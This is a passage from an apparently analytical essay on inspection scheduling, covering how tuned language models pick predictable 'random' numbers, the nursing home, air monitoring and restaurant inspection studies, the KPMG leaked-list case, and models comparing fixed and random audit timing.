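The base and tuned models differed more sharply on round numbers. With a range of 1 to 100, the base models chose multiples of 10, excluding 100, about 92 percent as often as uniform random selection would. The typical tuned model almost never chose them. It also chose numbers ending in 5 only 16 percent as often as uniform selection would, and among the remaining numbers it chose odd ones about twice as often as even ones. Ansari notes that avoiding endpoints and preferring odd numbers both fit Kubovy and Psotka's account of human choices, but avoiding round numbers does not.

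Suppose a regulator numbers its sites from 1 to 100 and asks such a model for a random number. Site 1 and the sites numbered in multiples of 10 would almost never be picked. The ten sites whose numbers end in 5 would be picked about a sixth as often as intended. More than a fifth of the sites would therefore be safe or nearly safe from selection, even without an instruction to avoid obvious choices. Telling the model to avoid numbers that look too neat would probably make this worse.

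In ranges with a limit above 10, the tuned models left out the same numbers but did not share a favourite. No number was the most likely answer in more than 42 percent of the tests on these models. A company that didn't know which model the regulator used could not predict which site the model would choose, but it would have a good idea that site 50 was unlikely to be chosen.

The tuned models in the 15 pairs had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Real sites also have names and histories as well as numbers. A regulator could counter this particular bias by shuffling the list with a randomiser before numbering it, but it could then just inspect the sites at the top of the shuffled list.

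Tuned models also avoid repeating numbers, much as the models avoided repeating letters in Foster's sequences. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for ten random integers from 0 to 10. In a fair draw, three of the ten numbers typically repeat earlier ones, and only about one sequence in 650 has no repeats. The base model's sequences looked much like fair draws, but for every tuned version the most common result was no repeats.

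West and Potts then had the models hide in one of seven places from a seeker who could see their probabilities and always checked the likeliest place. A model that hid at random would escape 86 percent of the time. The larger base model escaped 75.5 percent of the time, and its tuned versions escaped between 31 and 53 percent of the time. The tuned models were told that they were playing hide-and-seek, which gave them a reason to avoid obvious hiding places, but the seeker still found most of them in about two out of three rounds.

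### When the favourite is ruled out

Parikh's census of one-word answers can be used to estimate what a selector would choose if it had to avoid its favourite option. When the models named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91 percent of the time. Broccoli made up 83 percent of the vegetables other than carrot, and mango made up 77 percent of the fruits other than apple.

Suppose each condiment represents a site, and a regulator tells its model not to choose ketchup. If the model then chooses as the other models did when they didn't choose ketchup, a company that guesses mustard will be right 91 percent of the time, and the other permitted sites will share the remaining 9 percent of inspections. Without the rule, the company would guess ketchup and be right as often as the models choose it. If that were 80 percent of the time, for example, the rule would make the choice easier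 to guess.

For vegetables, carrot made up 92 percent of all answers. Ruling it out would lower the chance of guessing correctly only from 0.92 to 0.83, and carrot would never be selected.

These calculations make the large assumption that a model told to avoid the favourite will choose in the same way as the census models that avoided it without being told to. A model given that instruction may instead pick from a wider range of alternatives, or pick something stranger than mustard.

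Parikh ran one direct test of telling models to avoid obvious choices, asking 44 of them to name an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked simply for a fruit. Durian made up 44 percent of the answers and rambutan 34 percent. In the full census, about 83 percent of answers to the ordinary question were apple, so the instruction seems to have cut the chance of guessing correctly roughly in half. But a company that guessed both durian and rambutan would still have been right 78 percent of the time.

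This is evidence for the optimistic argument, because the answers did spread out. But they spread over a new and fairly small set, and the three most popular unusual fruits made up 84 percent of the answers. The fruits most people would think of first were unlikely to be chosen. The test also had no opponent trying to predict the answers, so it shows how the models respond to a request for something unusual, not how well they can avoid being predicted.

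Telling the selector to avoid obvious choices can lower the probability of guessing the selection and still weaken deterrence. A company can usually tell whether a selector would consider its site obvious, so it can work out from the instruction alone that an obvious site is safe from inspection.

### The unpredictability requirement in financial auditing

Financial auditors work under an instruction of this kind. The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires them to build an element of unpredictability into the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the audits of listed companies, has a similar requirement in AS 2301. These rules exist because employees who know what auditors normally check can hide a fraud somewhere else.

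AS 2301 suggests several ways to comply. Auditors can test accounts they would otherwise skip because the amounts or risks are small, pick individual items below their usual size limit, change the timing of their tests, or arrive unannounced. When a company has many locations, they can vary which ones they visit. All of these depart from the auditor's usual practice, and the standard does not require auditors to choose among them at random.

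The requirement is most useful where the usual practice leaves some items with no chance of being checked. Suppose an auditor checks every invoice above 10,000 euros and none of the 1,000 smaller ones. An employee can then submit false invoices for 9,000 euros with no risk from the audit. If the auditor also checks 20 of the smaller invoices, drawn at random, each has a 2 percent chance of selection. By the threshold *g*/(*g* + *F*), this deters a false invoice if the penalty for getting caught is at least 49 times what the invoice is worth to the employee. Dismissal and prosecution might well be that severe when the sum is small.

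If the auditor instead picks the 20 invoices by eye, with habits like those of the accounting students who sampled haphazardly, an invoice in an awkward place might have only a fifth of the intended chance of selection. Its probability of selection would then be 0.4 percent, and the penalty would have to be 249 times the gain.

Varying the locations carries a similar risk. An auditor with three warehouses might visit a different one each year until she has seen them all, because returning to the same one would seem predictable. After two years, the staff at all three know that she will visit the remaining one next. She would satisfy the wording of the standard better by drawing one of the three at random every year, even though she would sometimes visit the same warehouse twice in a row.

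## What audited parties learn from the calendar, notice and leaks

The staff at the third warehouse could foresee the auditor's visit even if she had chosen the order at random. Many inspection programmes have the same weakness. When a regulator must visit every site within a fixed period, staff at a recently visited site can assume that another inspection is unlikely for months.

### A deadline and an average

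US law requires nursing homes to be inspected at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, which leaves little room for surprise. If inspectors return to one home after six months, two other homes have to wait the full 15 months to keep the average at a year, because (6 + 15 + 15)/3 = 12. An agency could therefore return after six months in at most a third of cases, even if it left every other home until the legal limit.

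State agencies stay well within that limit. Gandhi and colleagues found that 74 percent of inspections took place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The hazard rate for the next routine inspection is near zero just after a visit, stays low until about week 35, then climbs to roughly 10 percent a week. If agencies made the same number of visits on a constant-hazard schedule, the rate would be about 1.9 percent every week.

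On that flat schedule, a home that cut corners for twelve weeks would have a 20 percent chance of being inspected in that time, whichever week it started. That is just enough to deter it if the stakes are those of the ten-site example. On the actual schedule, a home could cut corners from week 21 to week 32 and face almost no risk. Before week 21 it has to be more careful, because inspectors who find deficiencies return to check that the home has corrected them. Nearly all of these revisits are over within 20 weeks.

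Gandhi and colleagues plotted the risk of inspection in nine settings, which include New York City restaurants, mines, federal housing and four groups of manufacturers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects. The risk varied greatly between settings. The monthly hazard rises to near 60 percent for nursing homes, but never goes much above 3 percent for public housing or 2 percent for drug makers. A drug maker can therefore tell from the calendar which months are safer, but it can't tell when inspectors will come, because even in its riskiest month it has about a 98 percent chance of no inspection.

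These curves also pool sites that inspectors visit at different rates. Frequently inspected sites account for most of the short gaps and rarely inspected sites for most of the long ones, so the pooled curve may not match the risk at any single site.

### How nursing homes respond

Researchers rarely know what a firm does between inspections, because inspectors are usually the only people who record violations. Nursing homes are an exception because they must report daily staffing from payroll records, and they assess each patient's health at regular intervals.

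Gandhi and colleagues combined nine measures from these reports into an index of effort. Six measured hours of care per resident: total hours, and hours from registered nurses, administrators, full-time staff, overtime and weekend shifts. Another recorded whether the home used contract workers. The last two were the share of patients who were not physically restrained and the share who were not given antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep patients quiet.

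The researchers weighted the measures in the index by factor analysis, which treats each measure as a noisy sign of a single hidden quantity. A measure's loading shows how closely it follows that quantity. The index mainly measures staffing, because total hours had a loading of 0.99 and weekend hours 0.89. The loading for antipsychotics was 0.29, and those for restraints and contract workers were close to zero.

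The study compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle, allowing for changes that affected all homes in the same week. Effort jumped during an inspection and stayed somewhat high while revisits were possible. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection became likely. Homes in states with shorter cycles increased their effort more quickly, as expected if they were responding to the risk of inspection. For-profit homes responded slightly more than non-profit ones.

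Outside the inspection, these changes were small. Late in the cycle, effort was up to about 0.15 standard deviations above its mid-cycle level, with the standard deviation measuring a home's ordinary week-to-week variation. Total staffing varied by less than three minutes per resident per day.

### Staffing and deaths

Patient survival followed the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues found that the share of each week's patients who were still alive four weeks later was lower in the middle of the cycle and higher when an inspection was likely. Across the cycle, one standard deviation more effort went with 5.4 percent lower mortality. Effort varied by only about 0.15 standard deviations, so mortality would differ by about 0.8 percent between the quietest weeks and the weeks just before an inspection. That is a small change in one patient's risk, but it adds up across a country's nursing homes.

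Homes might have produced this pattern by admitting healthier patients when they expected inspectors. To check, the researchers predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, such as age, diagnoses and earlier hospital stays. Predicted survival hardly changed over the cycle, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.02 percent among all patients. The pattern also held when they followed patients for up to a year, so the extra effort did more than delay deaths by a few days.

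Almost all of the effect came from patients in their first 90 days at a home, many of whom had recently left hospital. Survival among long-term residents barely changed. The study was not an experiment, and things other than staffing may vary with the cycle. Managers might supervise care more closely before an inspection, for example. Gandhi and colleagues intend their index as a proxy for such changes, so the 5.4 percent is better read as the effect of everything a home does to prepare, not just staffing.

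### What the simulation adds

These findings all come from the existing, fairly regular schedule. To estimate what would happen under other schedules, Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which a home chooses its effort each week by weighing the cost of effort against the deficiencies inspectors would find if they came soon. The cost rises more steeply at higher levels of effort and is greater when effort changes suddenly. The researchers chose the costs that best reproduced the observed staffing pattern, then changed the hazard rate while keeping the number of inspections the same.

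| Schedule | Lives saved per year compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant hazard | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date known in advance | 771 | 56.3% |

In the simulation, unpredictable timing raises the number of lives saved by 10 percent, about as much as 10 percent more inspections would. It also reduces the regulator's information by 2.7 percent, because some homes go so long without a visit that the findings from their last inspection are out of date. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that the two schedules would be equally good for a regulator that valued each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year.

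The gain from spreading inspection risk evenly across weeks depends on how homes respond to that risk. Their effort increases quickly as the weekly risk rises from zero, then more slowly, so a small risk every week produces more total effort than a large risk in a few weeks. If homes ignored small risks and reacted only to large ones, spreading the risk evenly would reduce effort.

The observed data cannot show how homes would respond to a constant, low risk of inspection. The weekly risk was briefly about 2 percent as it climbed, but homes knew it would soon be much higher and were already preparing. A home with a permanent 2 percent risk would not have that reason to prepare. The model allows for this difference, but it assumes that homes know the risk and plan rationally around it.

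The 95 percent confidence interval for the 92 additional lives runs from 88 to 96. This range reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. A February summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) gave 851 lives saved under the current schedule and a gain of about 12 percent from unpredictability, so the estimates changed between then and the May version. The May version also claims that additional inspections save 50 percent more lives when their timing is unpredictable. But by its own totals, a quarter more inspections would save 247 lives under a constant hazard and 226 under the current pattern, a difference of about 9 percent.

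Giving every home the same chance of inspection each week would also break current law. If that chance were one in 53, about 29 percent of homes would wait longer than the legal limit of 15 months for their next inspection.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

A published calendar makes monitoring fully predictable. Under the federal Clean Air Act, for example, some air quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on dates that anyone can look up.

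Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure air quality on the other five days, when the monitors were off. Air quality in monitored areas was significantly worse on those days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially during periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of violating the standard.

Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. A city that fails the standard has its own reasons to want clean readings, so it counts as an audited party even though its job includes protecting residents from pollution.

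According to an American Economic Association summary of the research, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have high aerosol levels, and the gaps were strongly associated with wood product manufacturing and mining. This county-level pattern does not show which plants changed their output.

Nursing homes took weeks to raise their effort by a fraction of a standard deviation, while polluters near the monitors cut their emissions for a day at a time. A precise calendar is most useful to a firm that can change its behaviour easily, because it can limit its compliance to the days when it is monitored.

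### Inspections that are harder to predict

A legal deadline does not always produce such a clear cycle. *How Predictable are Environmental Compliance Inspections?* (Stafford, 2012) covers 6,430 US facilities that generated or handled large amounts of hazardous waste between 2000 and 2010. Regulators were supposed to inspect those that treated, stored or disposed of the waste at least once every two years.

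In the raw data, the chance of an inspection generally rose with the time since the last one. But once Stafford accounted for the facility's size, past violations, state and other characteristics, she could not reject the hypothesis that this chance was constant over time. For more than half of the gaps between inspections, her preferred model's predicted date was wrong by over a year, even though the model used some information that a facility would not have had in advance, such as the type of inspection that ended the gap.

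One likely reason is that these facilities receive several kinds of inspection, including routine evaluations, groundwater checks and sampling visits, which may not follow the same cycle. Nursing homes also get other visits, such as complaint investigations, but their routine inspection has its own tight deadline.

Stafford's result is weaker evidence of a constant hazard than it first appears. In the two models she used to test for one, the only alternatives were a hazard that kept rising or one that kept falling, so rises and falls could have cancelled out. Another model, in which the hazard could rise and then fall, fitted the data much worse, but an estimate that assumed no particular shape had a pronounced period in which the hazard fell. A facility can also gain from the calendar without predicting the date of an inspection. It only needs to find a period in which one is unlikely, and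 a model can be wrong by a year about the date and still identify the first few months as safe.

### When the inspector is already in the building

Restaurants can sometimes prepare for an inspection because they learn that the inspector is nearby. In Los Angeles County, Makofske compared each food business's results on days when it was the only one inspected in its building with its results on days when inspectors also visited a neighbour. Lasting differences between clean and dirty kitchens therefore could not explain the gap between the two sets of results.

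Inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations when a business had the only inspection that day than when there were several. They also found 16.3 percent more major critical violations, the most serious kind, or about one more in every 36 inspections. These figures probably understate the effect of a warning, because the first business inspected on a day with several inspections had no warning, and the records did not show which business that was.

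Las Vegas inspection records include each inspection's start time. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used them to compare inspections of the first restaurant visited in a casino, hotel or shopping mall with inspections made after the inspector had already visited another business there. The data covered 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants.

Restaurants inspected later received 5.7 demerits on average. When they were inspected first, they received 21 percent more demerits and were cited for 31 percent more critical violations. The gap in demerits was 46 percent before Makofske compared each restaurant with itself. More than half of that gap came from other differences, mainly in which restaurants tended to be inspected first.

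Inspectors might still choose to start with a restaurant that looks bad that day, or become less thorough as they get tired. Makofske ran several tests and found such explanations unlikely to account for the result. He also left out cases in which an inspector visited a restaurant's bar before the restaurant itself, because this reversed the usual order and might have reflected what the inspector saw on arrival.

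These results show how much restaurants can fix between the inspector's arrival and the start of their own inspection. Restaurants that expect a warning also have an incentive to let standards slip, but the results don't establish that they do. If a restaurant can correct a violation whenever an inspector visits a neighbour first, only surprise visits deter it. If deterrence requires a 0.2 chance of being caught, and the restaurant comes first in half of its visits, the total inspection probability would need to be 0.4.

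Warnings can also distort later enforcement. Las Vegas regulators lower a restaurant's grade if it commits the same serious violation in two consecutive inspections, and they return within 15 business days after a poor grade. Makofske points out that if some businesses can anticipate inspections, such rules may target the businesses that are worst at anticipating them rather than those with the worst hygiene.

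### Advance notice and visible preparations

Some regulators warn the audited party before an inspection. The FDA has generally inspected drug plants in the United States without warning, but it has often given foreign plants weeks of notice. Foreign visits are harder to arrange because inspectors may need visas, interpreters and help reaching a remote site.

In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants, building on a pilot programme in India and China. It said its inspectors had found serious deficiencies at foreign plants more than twice as often as at domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had time to prepare. Weeks of notice therefore did not allow every plant to hide or fix its problems. The comparison does not show how much the notice mattered, however, because foreign plants may have had more problems to begin with.

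Drug makers learn far more from a notice letter than from the calendar. A plant's chance of being inspected in a given month never rises much above 2 percent, however long it has been since the last inspection, so a plant with only the calendar to go by would usually be wrong to expect inspectors in any particular month. A letter with a date removes nearly all of that uncertainty. If inspectors always give six weeks' notice, a plant that hasn't received a letter also knows that it won't be inspected in the next six weeks.

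Audited parties might still get some warning without formal notice. A visa application or a request for a local interpreter could reveal the visit to someone who knows what to look for. A nursing home inspection takes almost five days on average and may involve a team of up to five people. A company with several homes in one town could alert the others once the team arrived at the first, although the inspectors might not plan to visit them.

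### Leaked lists

In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that included its staff's use of stolen information about upcoming inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects accounting firms by reviewing a selection of their audits, which it keeps confidential beforehand. KPMG had hired people from the Board, and they obtained its inspection lists, partly through a contact who still worked there. KPMG staff then reviewed audits on the lists and altered the paperwork before the inspectors saw it.

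A better draw would not have prevented the leak. A leaked list also distorts the inspection results, which a predictable calendar may not do. If a firm has 1,000 audits, of which 300 are deficient, a random sample of 50 should contain about 15 deficient ones. If staff see the list and repair ten of them, the inspectors find about five and conclude that 10 percent of the firm's audits are deficient, when the true rate is still 29 percent. The regulator then has less reason to inspect the firm again, and investors trust the firm's work more than they should.

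Nursing homes do not seem to have known in advance when inspectors would arrive. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates of inspections through a freedom of information request and found that staffing rose only once the inspectors were there. A patient advocacy organisation has passed on anecdotes of homes bringing in staff and supplies ahead of inspections. The public records appear to support these anecdotes because they give the date an inspection ended, and staffing rises several days before that date.

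They also found that homes did slightly worse when inspectors came sooner than usual. A visit ten weeks earlier was associated with about 0.1 more deficiencies. That is the direction one would expect if homes prepare for when an inspection is likely and early visits surprise them. Homes that knew the exact date could have prepared equally well for an early visit.

The staffing records are good evidence against widespread tip-offs, but they are averages over thousands of homes, so a few homes with a contact at the state agency would hardly affect them. They also would not show whether a home had used a tip to tidy its records or repair equipment without bringing in more staff.

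The two cases may differ partly because of how the inspectors work. The Board listed the audits it would review well in advance, so the lists could be stolen. State agencies that inspect nursing homes are short of staff and have to respond to complaints, within two days in the most severe cases. Gandhi and colleagues argue that these agencies could hardly set their inspection dates months ahead. There may often be no date set far enough in advance to leak.

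### When compliance is slow to change

Firms' ability to anticipate inspections might do little harm if they cannot start and stop complying quickly. A restaurant can throw out spoiled food when it hears that an inspector is next door, but it cannot replace its plumbing in time.

The Las Vegas results partly support this objection. Coming first mainly affected violations that a restaurant can correct quickly. Makofske found no statistically significant difference in imminent health hazards, the most serious category. Many of these could not be fixed even with several hours of warning. But inspectors rarely find such hazards, so there may have been too few in the data to detect a real difference.

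Whether a firm can correct a violation before an inspection depends on how much warning it has. An hour is enough to clean a counter but not to hire a nurse. A nursing home has more than half a year between inspections, which is enough time to reduce its staffing and rebuild it. The simulation heavily penalises rapid changes in effort, which explains why homes increase staffing gradually when the chance of inspection climbs steeply. Even with that penalty, inspections on a fixed date known in advance save 115 fewer lives a year than the current schedule.

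Slow adjustment limits the harm. A home that finds it expensive to lay off nurses and rehire them will keep more of them through the months when an inspection is unlikely. A permanent change, such as installing a sprinkler system, protects residents whether or not the home expects an inspection. But a new home that knows its first inspection is a year away can delay the installation and leave residents without sprinklers for most of that year.

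Inspectors could also discourage temporary improvements by detecting earlier lapses, but the nursing home estimates suggest that they mostly cannot detect them. In the model, inspection results depend on a weighted average of past effort in which each week counts a quarter as much as the week after it, so the last three weeks make up about 98 percent of the weight. The one-quarter estimate is imprecise, but even at the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval, the last three weeks make up about 91 percent. A home that neglected its patients in spring and recovered by autumn would look almost the same to inspectors as one that had never lapsed.

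Records can be easier to change than the conduct they describe, so the objection is weak when inspectors rely on documents. When KPMG staff revisited audits in 2016, the firm had already issued its opinions on them. It was too late to redo the audits, but staff could still change the papers that the inspectors would read.

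## The case for inspections that can be predicted

Surprise helps a regulator most when firms can quickly fix their conduct or paperwork before an inspection, but it also has drawbacks. Random selection will sometimes send an inspector back to a site too soon to find anything new, while another site waits years for a visit. The inspector may arrive when the only person who understands the records is away. If a regulator has few inspectors, random selection may also make a visit to any one site so unlikely that the risk deters nobody. On this view, surprise is a means of getting compliance or information, and a regulator should give it up whenever a predictable visit achieves the same with fewer drawbacks.

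### Three schedules with one visit a year

Take a site that a regulator inspects once every 12 months on average. Each month, the firm decides whether to violate. A violation gains it 1 if no inspector comes that month and costs it *F* if one does, so the threshold *g*/(*g* + *F*) is 1/(1 + *F*). The regulator could use any of these schedules:

- a fixed date, 12 months after the last visit
- a window, with the month drawn at equal odds from months 9 to 15
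- a constant risk of 1/12 every month

Inside the window, the risk rises from 1/7 in month 9 to certainty in month 15.

If *F* is 12, the threshold is 1/13, or about 0.077. The constant risk of 0.083 is just above it, so it deters the firm every month. Under the window, the firm violates for eight months, then complies until the inspector comes, which takes four months on average. Under the fixed date, it complies only in month 12.

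If *F* is 8, the threshold rises to 1/9, or about 0.111. The constant risk is now below the threshold in every month, so the firm never complies. The other two schedules work as well as before, because the risk in their dangerous months is at least 1/7.

With the lower penalty, the regulator can improve on all three by giving up surprise part of the time. It could promise not to inspect for three months after each visit, and then inspect with a probability of 1/9 each month. The average gap is still 12 months (3 + 9), but the firm now complies in nine of them.

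| Schedule | Months of compliance in 12, *F* = 12 | Months of compliance in 12, *F* = 8 | Firm's gain over 12 months, *F* = 12 | Firm's gain over 12 months, *F* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Window | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Constant risk | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Three safe months, then 1/9 a month | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The constant risk is the best schedule for a regulator that can deter firms all year, but it has little margin for error. It fails completely if *F* is below 11, whereas the window still secures four months of compliance unless *F* is below 6. In practice, firms differ in what they stand to lose, so a regulator that misjudged *F* would lose the compliance of only some firms.

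### Crackdowns

Police forces concentrate their effort in a similar way when they announce a crackdown, a limited period of unusually heavy enforcement. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) showed that this can be part of the best strategy for police with a variety of aims. The crackdowns it covers are arbitrary, in that the people affected are not notably more inclined to offend than anyone else, and they are publicised before people decide whether to offend.

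A police force might have enough patrols to give speeding drivers a 10 percent chance of a ticket on every road. If 40 percent of drivers slow down at those odds, and all of them would at 20 percent, spreading the patrols evenly stops 40 percent of speeding. Announcing that every patrol will work on one half of the roads stops all speeding there and none elsewhere, which makes 50 percent if traffic is the same on both halves. But if 60 percent of drivers slowed down at the lower odds, the even spread would be better. Concentrating the patrols stops more speeding when doubling the odds of a ticket more than doubles the number of drivers who slow down.

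A police force can choose which roads to patrol by lot, but then it has to publish the result. If it kept the result secret, drivers would expect a 10 percent chance of a ticket, and only 40 percent of them would slow down. An inspectorate that can deter everyone has to keep its draw secret, but one that can't may deter more people by announcing it.

*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005), an earlier version of the work, showed that crackdowns can be optimal even when police care only about minimising crime. The published article found support for the theory in traffic data from the Belgian police. That evidence concerns drivers, who make many small decisions and hear about speed checks on the news, and it may not carry over to firms.

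Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the same reasoning to decide when a teacher should reveal what an exam will cover. Suppose the exam covers two topics out of ten, and a student gains 1 for each examined topic she has learned. If the teacher keeps the topics secret, learning any one of the ten is worth 0.2 on average. A student for whom learning a topic takes 0.1 of effort, in the same units, studies all ten, and a student for whom it takes 0.5 studies none. If the teacher announces the topics, both learn those two. Lazear concludes that a teacher should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard. He also favours predictable monitoring when monitoring is very expensive, and random monitoring otherwise.

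When a crackdown is predictable, everyone outside it knows they are safe from inspection. That is acceptable for speeding, where the harm adds up across many drivers and stopping half of it is worthwhile. It works less well where a single violation does most of the damage. If a regulator openly leaves half of its chemical plants unwatched, a careless operator knows where violations will go unnoticed. Offenders may also move to where they are not watched. If drivers in a hurry switch to unpatrolled roads, the crackdown reduces speeding by less than an estimate that ignores this movement would suggest.

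### When violations leave traces

The three-schedule example assumes that a violation leaves no trace once the month is over. This fits a dirty counter better than a missing sprinkler or a false entry in the accounts. If violations stayed visible until the next visit and the firm paid *F* for each month in violation, the fixed date would deter the firm all year. An inspector in month 12 would be certain to find a violation from month 2, and the firm would pay *F* for a month that had gained it only 1.

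A penalty that does not grow with the length of the violation is weaker. If the firm pays a single fine of 8, it can violate all year, gain 11 and lose 8. A single fine of 12 would leave it slightly worse off than if it had complied.

Lasting evidence therefore removes the most obvious advantage of surprise. Economists have worked out the cheapest inspection schedule in this case, using a model in which a *principal*, such as an investor, pays an *agent*, such as the founder of a start-up, but cannot see whether he works. The project can end in a public breakthrough or a public breakdown, and the founder's work raises the rate of breakthroughs and lowers the rate of breakdowns. Each inspection costs the investor a fixed amount and reveals whether the founder has ever shirked. If he has, she ends the project and he loses all his future earnings from it. She commits to a schedule in advance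 and wants the cheapest one that keeps him working until the breakthrough.

If work speeds up breakthroughs by more than it delays breakdowns, the main task is innovation, and the investor should inspect at fixed intervals. If it delays breakdowns by more, the main task is maintenance, and she should inspect at random times with a constant hazard rate. If the two effects are equal, both schedules cost the same.

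The saving can be seen in the example of a founder who earns a salary of 1 a year while his project lasts, whether or not he works. The project closes for reasons unrelated to his work at a rate of one a year. If he works, breakthroughs, which also end the project, arrive at the same rate. He can therefore expect half a year's salary if he works and a full year's if he shirks.

If the investor inspects every 8.3 months, a founder who shirks can also expect only half a year's salary before the project closes or she catches him, so he gains nothing by shirking. When he works, only a quarter of projects last until the first inspection, a sixteenth until the second, and so on, so the investor pays for an average of a third of an inspection per project. If she inspected at random with a constant hazard rate, she would need to average one inspection a year. Projects last half a year on average,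 so she would pay for half an inspection per project, 50 percent more than with the fixed schedule.

### How shirking changes the agent's attitude to risk

The difference arises because the founder's conduct affects how long the project lasts. Let *x* be the chance that a project reaches a given inspection date if the founder works. This is also the chance that the investor has to pay for that inspection. A shirking founder's project lasts longer, and at these rates it reaches the same date with probability √*x*.

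At the 8.3-month date, *x* is 0.25, so the inspection catches a shirking founder half the time. The investor could instead toss a coin to choose between an early date with an *x* of 0.4 and a late one with an *x* of 0.1. The inspection's expected cost would be the same, because the average *x* is still 0.25. But she would catch a shirking founder only 47 percent of the time, the average of √0.4 and √0.1. Because the square root curve bends downwards, any mixture of dates catches a shirking founder less often than a single date with the same expected cost.

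For an operator whose job is to keep a plant safe, the curve bends the other way. Neglect leads to accidents that close the plant. If neglect doubles the closure rate, a neglected plant is still open on the inspection date with probability *x*². The inspector then catches a negligent operator 6.25 percent of the time with the single date and 8.5 percent of the time with the coin toss.

The agent's attitude to risk over the timing of punishment depends on what he does. A negligent operator becomes impatient because the plant may not last, so a punishment that could come tomorrow worries him more than one fixed for next year. A shirking founder becomes more patient because his project will probably still be running when a distant inspection date arrives.

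Only a constant hazard rate of inspection keeps the operator equally tempted to stop working at every moment. If the plant's owner instead varied the timing as widely as possible, inspecting either almost at once or very late, an operator who got through the first few weeks would know he was safe and would stop working. Suppose a careful operator earns 0.5 a year at a plant that closes at a rate of one a year, and a negligent one earns 2 a year at a plant that closes at twice that rate. The owner then needs an average of two inspections per plant at a constant hazard rate, and about 2.4 at fixed intervals.

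### How far this supports fixed dates

Random and fixed inspection timing cost the same when work has no overall effect on how long the project lasts and inspections reveal all past conduct. Surprise inspections have a clear advantage in the three-schedule example because the inspector sees only the current month. Regulators should therefore find out how long evidence of a violation lasts before they pay for unpredictability.

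The case for spacing visits apart is stronger when inspections can miss past shirking. An agent who has just passed an inspection would probably pass another the next week, even if he shirked in between, because he would have had little time to leave evidence. Fixed intervals are then best for innovation and for some maintenance. Where neglect sharply raises the risk of a breakdown, the cheapest schedule has a period without inspections after each visit, some chance of an inspection on the day that period ends, and a constant hazard rate of inspection from then on. The period without inspections is shorter when neglect leaves evidence sooner.

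The conclusion changes again if evidence of shirking disappears once the agent goes back to work. He can then shirk for most of the period and work hard just before a fixed inspection date, as students cram for an exam. If the evidence disappears quickly enough, random inspections are best. Nursing homes seem close to this case, since Gandhi and colleagues found that they slackened after an inspection and worked harder before the next.

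The model's case for fixed inspection dates is weaker for safety regulators than for investors or research funders, because safety regulators mostly inspect maintenance and much of the evidence is easy to clean up. The model also assumes that a single failed inspection ends the project. Few regulators would close a plant over one bad month, and a milder penalty would give the firm more to gain from shirking until the inspection.

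Predictable inspections can also be used to check self-reports. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a firm that is supposed to achieve compliance, maintain it and disclose any lapse. While the firm reports that it is complying, the regulator inspects at regular intervals and would impose the largest possible fine if it found a false report. The regulator stops inspecting while the firm admits to a lapse. Known dates work here because the regulator is checking whether a report is true, and a lapse persists until the firm fixes it, even if the firm knows when the inspector will arrive.

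### Inspecting to learn

Regulators also inspect to find out which firms are safe. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies how this purpose conflicts with deterrence. In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, and the firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone, and the regulator may value that information for its own sake.

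If the regulator cares only about the audited party's effort, the best inspection schedule has a constant hazard rate. A fixed date would encourage *window dressing*, where the party times its effort to the inspection. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are best, because a random visit may come when there is little left to learn.

Suppose a firm's quality is redrawn at random moments, once a year on average, with an 80 percent chance of coming out high. A month after passing an inspection, the firm has only a 1.6 percent chance of low quality, so another visit would almost always confirm the earlier result. The chance rises to 12.6 percent after a year and 17.3 percent after two, but it never goes above 20 percent. Waiting therefore makes an inspection much more informative at first, but further delay eventually adds little.

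This explains the schedule that Varas and colleagues recommend when both purposes matter. A firm that has just been inspected gets a "holiday" of fixed length. When it ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms immediately and puts the others on a list from which it draws at a constant rate, however long they have been on it. The holiday spares the regulator visits that would reveal little. It resembles the three safe months in the earlier schedule, but those let a regulator with a weak penalty concentrate the risk of inspection in the remaining months.

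They expect fixed inspection dates to suit firms that already care about quality, and give aircraft as an example. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurant inspections are typically random. An airline already has strong reasons to avoid a crash, so the check mainly has to find unintended wear. A firm that would cheat if it could is less suited to a guaranteed period without inspections, however useful the information from a scheduled visit would be.

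### Letting inspectors choose

A random draw also prevents inspectors from using what they know about a site. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested how much this matters in an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, covering 960 highly polluting plants. J-PAL, the research centre that ran the project, reports in its summary of the same title that the researchers assigned 481 plants to additional inspections and left 479 for comparison. Each treated plant was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. Inspectors could not choose which plants received these visits.

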